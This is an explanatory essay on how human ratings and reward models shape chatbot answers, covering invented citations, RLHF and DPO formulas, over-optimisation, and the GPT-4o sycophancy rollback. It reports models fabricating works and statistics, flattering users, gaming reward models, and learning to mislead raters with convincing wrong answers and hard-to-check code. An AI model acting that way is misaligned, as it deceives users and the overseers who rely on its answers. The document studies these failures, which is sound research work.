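People with relevant expertise have also missed invented works. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which didn't exist. The list credited the invented novels to real authors and described their plots, much as answer B does. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly by Isabel Allende. A syndication company supplied the list, and the freelancer who compiled it admitted using AI without checking the results.

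Lawyers made a similar mistake in 2023, in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*. They filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined two of them. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, the lawyers said they hadn't understood that ChatGPT "was not a search engine".

Peer reviewers in computer science have also let invented references through. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025.

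Xu and colleagues found untraceable references in 486 of 56,381 papers (0.86%) from eight other conferences. The share of papers with any invalid reference, including real works cited with badly wrong details, averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. AI is a likely cause of the rise, but some untraceable references predate chatbots, and Xu and colleagues could rarely tell where a particular one came from.

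They also surveyed researchers. Of the 30 who had reviewed papers, 77% said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. A paper often has 30 to 50 references, so at two minutes each, a reviewer would need 60 to 100 minutes just to confirm that the works exist.

None of these people were rating answers to train a chatbot, and many of them never looked the works up. The cases show how easily an invented work can get past someone who reads without searching, even in their own field. They don't show how often raters fail, and a rater with instructions and paid time to check sources could do much better. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* cites an analysis of invented references in papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, which found that every one had errors in several bibliographic fields. Anyone who looked one up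 would have had more than one chance to notice.

### Polished answers with buried errors

Citations can make an answer look more accurate than it is, even when the sources exist. In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, published a study of how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely "to contain buried factual errors".

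Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of 12,542 responses contained at least one factual error. Claude had the best average score for the quality of its sources, yet 41% of its answers contained an error, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's. In one answer, Claude attributed two quotations to Raul Grijalva, a politician who had died months earlier. The source attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. A rater could easily miss this error because the surname is right and the quotations are real.

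Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which also makes mistakes. The company reports that the model's grades matched those of its expert panel 86% of the time. The 14% disagreement rate is higher than ChatGPT's error rate, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the gap between ChatGPT and Claude is probably too large to come from grading errors alone.

Professional-looking answers may also contain errors more often simply because they probably make more claims, each of which could be wrong. If 2% of claims are false, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has about a 33% chance. Each claim in the longer answer is just as reliable, but a rater would have to check four times as many claims to approve the answer with the same confidence.

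## How ratings become a score and the score changes the answers

A rater's vote for answer B over another answer affects what a chatbot writes in two steps. First, a reward model turns many such votes into a score. Then further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Both steps follow short formulas, which show how a modest majority for B can produce a chatbot that nearly always answers like B.

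### From votes to a score

Most developers assume that votes follow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer $y$ to a request $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. The score gap can also be calculated from the win rate. If 60% of raters prefer B to C, B's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

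Nobody observes these scores, so the reward model has to infer them from votes. Training adjusts it to reduce the average of the following loss over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of B, the average loss is lowest when B leads by 0.405. A wider lead would add more loss on the minority's votes than it would remove on the majority's.

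Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is a form of logistic regression. A language model turns the request and answer into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. For the score to penalise invented titles, raters have to vote against them, and some of the numbers have to differ between real and invented titles. InstructGPT's reward model had only 6 billion parameters, although it scored chatbots with up to 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller size to save computation and because training a larger model could be unstable. The reward model probably held less information about obscure novels than the largest chatbot it scored.

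The votes determine only the differences between scores, so a fault that both answers share largely cancels out. If a rater compares two lists that each contain two invented novels, the vote teaches the reward model almost nothing about invented novels, even if the rater looked up every title. The votes also leave the zero point arbitrary, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to make the raters' own example answers average zero.

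### From the score to new answers

In the reinforcement learning step, developers adjust the chatbot to get high scores without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the chatbot's answers, and is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The number $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted from the score for each unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the chatbot near the kind of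 answers for which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

This problem has an exact solution. For each request, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to maximise for that request then equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

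The first term doesn't depend on the chatbot, and the second is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The ideal chatbot therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. If the starting model could never list five real novels about beekeepers, the ideal chatbot won't either, however highly that list would score.

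### How a small majority becomes a large one

Suppose that the starting model gives only two answers to the beekeeper request: B, with its two invented novels, 20% of the time, and C, with three real ones and an abstention, 80% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer B, it scores 0.405 more than C. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B against C by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.405}{0.1}\right) = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

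The odds rise from 0.25 to about 14.4, and B's share of the answers rises from 20% to about 94%. The table gives B's share after ideal training for other votes and other values of β.

| Raters who prefer B | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |

Training pushes B's share beyond the raters' 60–40 split because it favours higher-scoring answers, and B has the higher score. Only the penalty keeps B's share below 100%. Moving that share from 20% to 94% raises the average score by 0.30 and the penalty by 0.13. Going on to 100% would raise the average score by only 0.026, but the penalty by 0.033.

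Suppose every rater who searches for the titles votes for C and every rater who doesn't votes for B. B's share goes to 94% if 40% of raters search and to 0.4% if 60% do, so a change in the habits of one rater in five would nearly reverse the outcome.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal. A chatbot can give an enormous number of answers to any request, and computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for each one. Developers instead sample some answers, score them and adjust the chatbot in small steps for a limited time. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), restricts the size of each step. Each adjustment also affects answers to other requests, because they all come from the same network. The percentages in the table show which way the training pushes and how strongly, but they don't predict what a particular chatbot will do.

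### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can aim at the same solution without training a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal chatbot to express the score in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Votes depend only on the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Substituting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the chatbot itself:

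$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the effect is larger when the chatbot currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In the beekeeper example, the loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals 0.405, which corresponds to a 94% share for B, as before.

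DPO takes less computation than PPO because the chatbot doesn't have to write new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and at single-turn dialogue. But DPO learns from the same votes, so if raters approve lists with invented novels, it also makes such lists more probable.

### What a single number loses

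A score gap of 0.405 in favour of B, like a single vote, doesn't show why raters preferred B, and the reason affects how the reward model should score answers to the next request. If raters wanted a complete list, a list of five real novels about lighthouse keepers should score well even if it expresses doubt about one of them. If they disliked the doubt, that list should score worse than a confident one that includes invented novels. The reward model can learn which reason applies only from other comparisons, in which the more complete answer isn't also the more confident one.

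The number also doesn't show which raters disagreed. The Bradley-Terry formula treats a 60–40 split as random variation around a shared standard, as if each rater might have voted the other way on another day. That is reasonable when two answers are close in quality. But if the 40% voted for C because they had searched and found something the others didn't know, the formula still gives their votes no extra weight.

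If nobody searches, raters vote on B as they would on a list of five real novels that looked equally good, so these comparisons don't train the reward model to score the real list higher.

Some developers keep separate scores for different qualities. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual versions of this approach still combine the scores into one number to train a chatbot, which can exploit that number in the same way. A separate score for truthfulness would also need votes from people who had checked the facts.

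### Reward models exaggerate style

The worked example assumed that the reward model predicts raters' votes correctly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this assumption for five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite them to contain more of it. The model then reversed the change in a second rewrite, so that both versions in each pair were its own rewrites. Three people voted on each pair, and four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored it.

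The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and lowest for lists, which people also liked. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so people mildly disliked what the reward models scored higher.

Some of the conflict would remain even with a perfect reward model, because a majority of three votes is noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues also point out that people may notice a feature more easily when it is the main difference between two answers. In ordinary comparisons, where answers differ in many ways, raters may penalise padding or jargon less.

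The votes used to train the reward models help explain the result. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. These preferences partly reflect other strengths of those answers, but a reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding the feature itself, which is easy to detect and occurs in answers on every subject. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the preference. Under the formula for the ideal chatbot, with β = 0.1, a 54.4% preference multiplies the odds of an answer with jargon by about six, even if the reward model predicts the votes exactly.

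Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by training the reward models on extra pairs in which GPT-4o had rewritten the losing answer to contain more of the unwanted feature. The conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change on a standard test of reward models. It fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, but rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and sycophancy. The method works only for features that a developer has thought to correct. A developer could build similar pairs around invented titles, but would first have to establish which titles were real.

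In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied what a reward model learns from a particular set of votes. They compared two versions of a small, 435-million-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The later version was also trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in that dataset for 19 features, then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to or took from an answer's score.

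The later version scored harmless answers 2.09 points above harmful ones, other things being equal, while the earlier version had scored them 0.85 points below. An eloquent answer still gained 0.81 points, down from 1.40. So the reward model learned much of what Anthropic intended it to learn from the votes.

The later version still gave the higher score to the answer that raters had rejected in 26% of pairs, including 8% where the earlier version had agreed with the raters. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because roughly one vote in four in HH-RLHF went to the worse answer, judging by how often Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed. A perfect judge would therefore also disagree with about a quarter of the votes. GPT-4 Turbo's labels fit this explanation, since they agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions did, but on only 34% of those where neither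 did.

Tone also affected the scores. When Revel and colleagues had another model reword a small sample of answers without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the votes fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only a change in how positive the text sounded made the reward model significantly more likely to disagree with a vote it had previously matched. The change raised the odds by only 12% or 13%, and larger reward models may be less sensitive to tone.

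### Over-optimisation

As training pushes the score higher, the chatbot's answers can start to get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Measuring this directly would take a very large number of human votes, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to choose between pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those choices. They then trained chatbots to score highly on the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the chatbots' answers.

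The smaller models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then fell. Gao and colleagues found this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

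where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at $d = a/b$. The researchers chose that formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per request, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

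The gold model stands in for the raters, so the experiment measures how far a chatbot departs from their judgement, whether or not that judgement is correct. If raters approve lists with invented novels, a chatbot may still write such lists when its gold-model score is highest. Stopping training at that point prevents only the further damage caused by the reward model's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues showed that random noise in the scores doesn't fully explain the fall in quality. If a score were the true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, raising it would improve quality by less than the score rose, but quality would never decline. There must be another cause, such as the chatbot moving towards unusual answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers. The worst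 has a starting probability of only 2%, but an irrelevant feature gives it the highest score. Because it is rare, the scores look reliable on the starting model's answers. Training then makes it common. Under the formula for the ideal chatbot, with β = 0.1, an answer that leads all others by half a point would go from 2% to about 75%.

The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but in Gao's experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the penalty can reduce reward hacking significantly but also limits how much the chatbot can improve.

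DPO has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two similar methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model relied most on length, the simplest feature available, but correcting for length didn't stop the decline.

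More votes help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a chatbot can gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence may not exceed $K$:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

When comparisons are the bottleneck, increasing them from 3,000 to 300,000 raises this limit by only about a quarter. The best value of $K$ also grows with the logarithm of $M$, so a developer with few comparisons should stop close to the starting model. The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the best gain for the smallest reward model, and it still fitted well when random noise changed a third of the votes. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted the smallest model's results almost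 equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact curve.

Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula on human votes or on a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning. The formula also describes progress towards whatever the voters prefer. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons from raters who don't search would make predictions of those raters' votes more accurate, but answer B would still score above answer C.

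## Whether the training makes answers truer or only more convincing

If training moves a chatbot towards whatever raters approve, it should make answers truer when raters can spot the mistakes, and mainly more convincing when they can't. Published results mostly fit this prediction, though few studies test the same model before and after each training step.

### Invented content in InstructGPT's answers

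Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT invented content in 21% of its answers to closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That comparison leaves out the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2022 web page about InstructGPT gave results for all three stages, averaged over models of different sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
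|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain answers with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The web page's 17.2% for InstructGPT is a little lower than the paper's 21%, possibly because the two figures average over different versions of the model. Either way, supervised fine-tuning on example answers cut GPT-3's rate of invented content by about four fifths. Reinforcement learning based on raters' rankings then more than doubled the reduced rate, though it stayed below GPT-3's.

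Longer answers might explain the increase, since an answer with more claims is more likely to contain an invented one. If each claim were as reliable as before, going from 7.8% to 17.2% would take about 2.3 times as many claims per answer. The web page doesn't give answer lengths, so the increase could come from less reliable claims or only from longer answers. Either way, a reader of InstructGPT's summaries is more likely to come across an invented detail.

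Raters nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They were judging every kind of request, and only about 9% of the customer requests used for the reward model involved summarizing, answering questions about a supplied text or extracting information. The reward model therefore had few examples from which to learn that adding details that aren't in the supplied text is a fault.

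Closed-domain answers are easier for raters to check because they can compare a summary, for example, with the article on the same screen. The reward model also receives the article as part of the request, so it can in principle learn to give a lower score to a summary that adds information that isn't in the article. A request for five novels about beekeepers comes with no text to check the answer against, so the closed-domain figures are a poor guide to how often InstructGPT invented titles.

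Even the closed-domain rates depend on what raters noticed, and Hosking's participants missed most such errors, especially in answers that sounded authoritative. If InstructGPT sounded surer than GPT-3, raters may have missed more of its made-up claims, in which case the true improvement would be smaller than reported.

### Common falsehoods, hedging and reading tests

The score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, stayed at about 21% or 22% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then doubled during reinforcement learning from raters' rankings. This may be because educated raters recognise many popular misconceptions without looking them up, so their rankings contained some information about those misconceptions. However, Ouyang and colleagues found that the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

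Another prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they weren't certain. InstructGPT tended to withhold an answer rather than confidently state something false, and GPT-3 was worse at this. So training had made the model more likely to abstain when a user asked it to.

InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the density of the ball. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect they caused the hedging by telling raters to reward humility about what one knows, which the reward model then learned to score highly. Instructions can evidently overcome raters' usual dislike of hedges, but a general instruction to reward doubt doesn't teach the model which answers it should doubt.

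During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT's scores fell on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a supplied passage. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into this stage, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, on translation, and on a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. Raters therefore preferred a model that was less accurate on some questions with checkable answers, although customers rarely sent such questions.

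Lin, Gao and colleagues were more pessimistic about post-training as a whole. They observed that the usual combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did not improve factual accuracy and often led to more false statements. Like Goldberg, they found that training a model on unfamiliar facts can make it more likely to invent facts.

### GPT-4's accuracy and calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has evidence for both sides. On the company's internal tests of factual accuracy, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Both models had gone through post-training, so the gap includes any gain from GPT-4's better pretraining.

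TruthfulQA is a better test of whether answers become truer or only more convincing. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 scored only slightly higher on it than GPT-3.5, and afterwards it scored much higher. But on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, its average score barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. This fits OpenAI's earlier view that post-training mostly brings out what a base model can already do. GPT-4 became less likely to repeat popular falsehoods but learned little that was new.

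The same report measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of success. If a model is 80% confident in each of 1,000 answers and 800 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers. Researchers usually sort answers into groups with similar confidence and average the mismatch:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

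Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. On a subset of the MMLU exam, GPT-4's confidence was off by an average of 0.7 percentage points before post-training (an error of 0.007) and 7.4 points after it (0.074). Confidence here means the probability the model gave to a letter from A to D, not a phrase such as "I'm certain".

Reinforcement learning can have this effect even if no rater is fooled. Suppose a base model gives two possible answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and those are also their chances of being right. A reward model that can't tell which one is right might score them 0.7 and 0.3. Under the formula for the ideal chatbot, with β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the more likely answer by about 55. This raises its probability from 70% to 99%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

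Most users never see these probabilities, but a developer who wants a chatbot to abstain when its confidence is low needs them to be accurate. A low probability may also be one of the few signs inside a model that it is inventing a title. The effect may be larger or smaller for a list of novels, because GPT-4 is an old model and multiple-choice letters are much simpler than book titles.

### More approval, but no more correct answers

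In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether approval and correctness rise together. They measured both before and after reinforcement learning, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually around 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had determined which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

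The researchers first fine-tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models on example answers. They then trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments in the same reading task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own requests.

There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This was close to what people did in a pilot study, where those who checked programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests each on average. Passing the two tests correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one rater and another (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

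For the main experiment, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the reading answers. These raters could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

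Correctness barely changed after reinforcement learning, while approval rose in all three set-ups. The table gives raters' results before and after.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
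| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's summary gives the increases in false approvals as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved wrong answers about 60% more often than before in both cases. On the reading task, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

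Laziness doesn't seem to explain the results. Raters used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after the training (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for at least 71% of raters in every set-up, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and raters approved far fewer of the remaining wrong answers. The problem therefore came from the original reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

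After reinforcement learning, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Before, it had sometimes begun by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which raters noticed. Both versions made up evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example about open-access publishing, the trained model supported its answer with made-up statistics formatted as quotations, and a rater approved the answer because of them.

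Training changed the programs in a similar way. The earlier model's incorrect programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass every test the rater wrote. One that did so passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters struggled more to follow it and relied more on the few tests they wrote.

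In terms of the beekeeper lists, training reduced the errors that raters could see, such as contradictions and irrelevant evidence, but not the ones they had to look up. The answers were correct no more often than before.

### What the model and the reward model couldn't read

Three other researchers who planned to build on the study later examined its published code and found two problems with the reading task. One was that the reward models were not given the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward an argument that sounded right without being able to check it against the passage.

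The model in training received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut it to 482 tokens. The critics gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that about 88% of the shortened passages did not. A model without that information can do little except guess and argue well. The published starting model chose answer B 88.5% of the time.

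The critics first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward model. The reward score rose during training while accuracy fell from roughly 52% to 50%. They then gave the full passage to both the model being trained and the reward model, and accuracy rose to about 70%.

But they had also replaced Llama 2, which couldn't take in passages that long, with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. When they kept those changes but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. Access to the longer passages probably explains most of the improvement, while the original decline may have depended on the older model or its prompts.

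The critics re-ran only this set-up and had no human raters. They also found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited every program to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code. But they didn't expect these limits to explain most of the programming result. They accepted that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and doubted only that the experiment showed how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

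Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the article from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They added that many training systems shorten long inputs, even if the largest companies have the resources to avoid this, and that they had not told the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

The reply justifies withholding the passage from the reward model better than it justifies shortening it for the chatbot. Raters may be too hurried to read 5,000 tokens, but that is no reason to keep them from the chatbot, and a developer who wanted correct answers would provide the full passage. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what standard training does to a model that could have answered correctly.

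The experiment is better evidence about a model that lacks the facts and has to satisfy a judge who can't check them. A chatbot is in that position when a user asks for five novels about beekeepers and it can recall only three. But the model in the experiment had to choose an answer and had a one in two chance of guessing correctly. A chatbot can abstain, and a title it makes up will hardly ever match a real novel.

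The human results are also hard to dismiss. Whatever was missing during training, the raters had the whole passage when they judged the answers, and they approved many more wrong ones than before. The critics' experiment doesn't contradict this. A model that is right 70% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were.

Training can make a chatbot much more accurate while raters still approve nearly as many wrong answers, because the remaining mistakes are more convincing. In the original study, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% after training. If the share of correct answers had risen from 50% to 70%, raters would have approved about 23 wrong answers out of every 100 answers before training and about 21 afterwards.

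Developers who read samples themselves may not notice this kind of change, since a convincing wrong answer can fool them too. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the network's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

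Developers also train chatbots on feedback from users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025. The company withdrew the update the following week because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, explained that the update was meant to make the chatbot's personality feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the chatbot's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

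The second account gave more detail about the training. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that it had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

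A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal and two points higher on users' clicks. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer wins by a point. If clicks make up 40% of the total, the flattering answer leads by

$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 2 = 0.2$$

The main signal still favours the frank answer as strongly as before, but training now favours the flattering one.

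OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. OpenAI reported that its evaluations before release generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. ISPR's *Perils of presence* reprints a passage of the second account that describes a choice between these impressions and the positive test results. OpenAI went ahead with the release. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and user trials over the testers' impressions.

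The trial couldn't have given much warning, because it measured the same thing the new signal rewarded. Users who like flattery when they click will probably like it in a trial too. The testers judged the chatbot's overall manner and had only a vague impression to weigh against the figures.

Paid raters and users judge answers under different conditions, so the update isn't evidence against paid ratings. A paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's request, follows written criteria and may have time to search. Users judge answers to their own questions, by whatever standard they like, and only when they feel like clicking. They may also already believe what the chatbot is agreeing with, so flattery works on them in a way that it doesn't on a rater. OpenAI didn't say in these passages what made up its main reward signal. If it included paid ratings, they were part of what had been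 holding sycophancy back.

The two accounts also contain no measurements of factual accuracy, so they can't establish that the update made ChatGPT's answers less true. But they show that users can keep approving of the answers while the answers get worse in a way nobody is measuring.

When an answer includes invented novels, the timing of a rating matters as much as who gives it. Users who receive answer B may click thumbs-up before looking for any of the books, and few are likely to change the rating later. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might capture some of the disappointment of users who can't find the books, but a fall in satisfaction weeks later wouldn't identify the two titles that caused it.

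## A model that covers every field and raters who do not

The same chatbot recommends novels and answers questions about tax law, bread and cancer treatment. Developers can't collect ratings on every subject, so they have people rate answers to a sample of requests and rely on the reward model to predict how people would rate answers to the rest.

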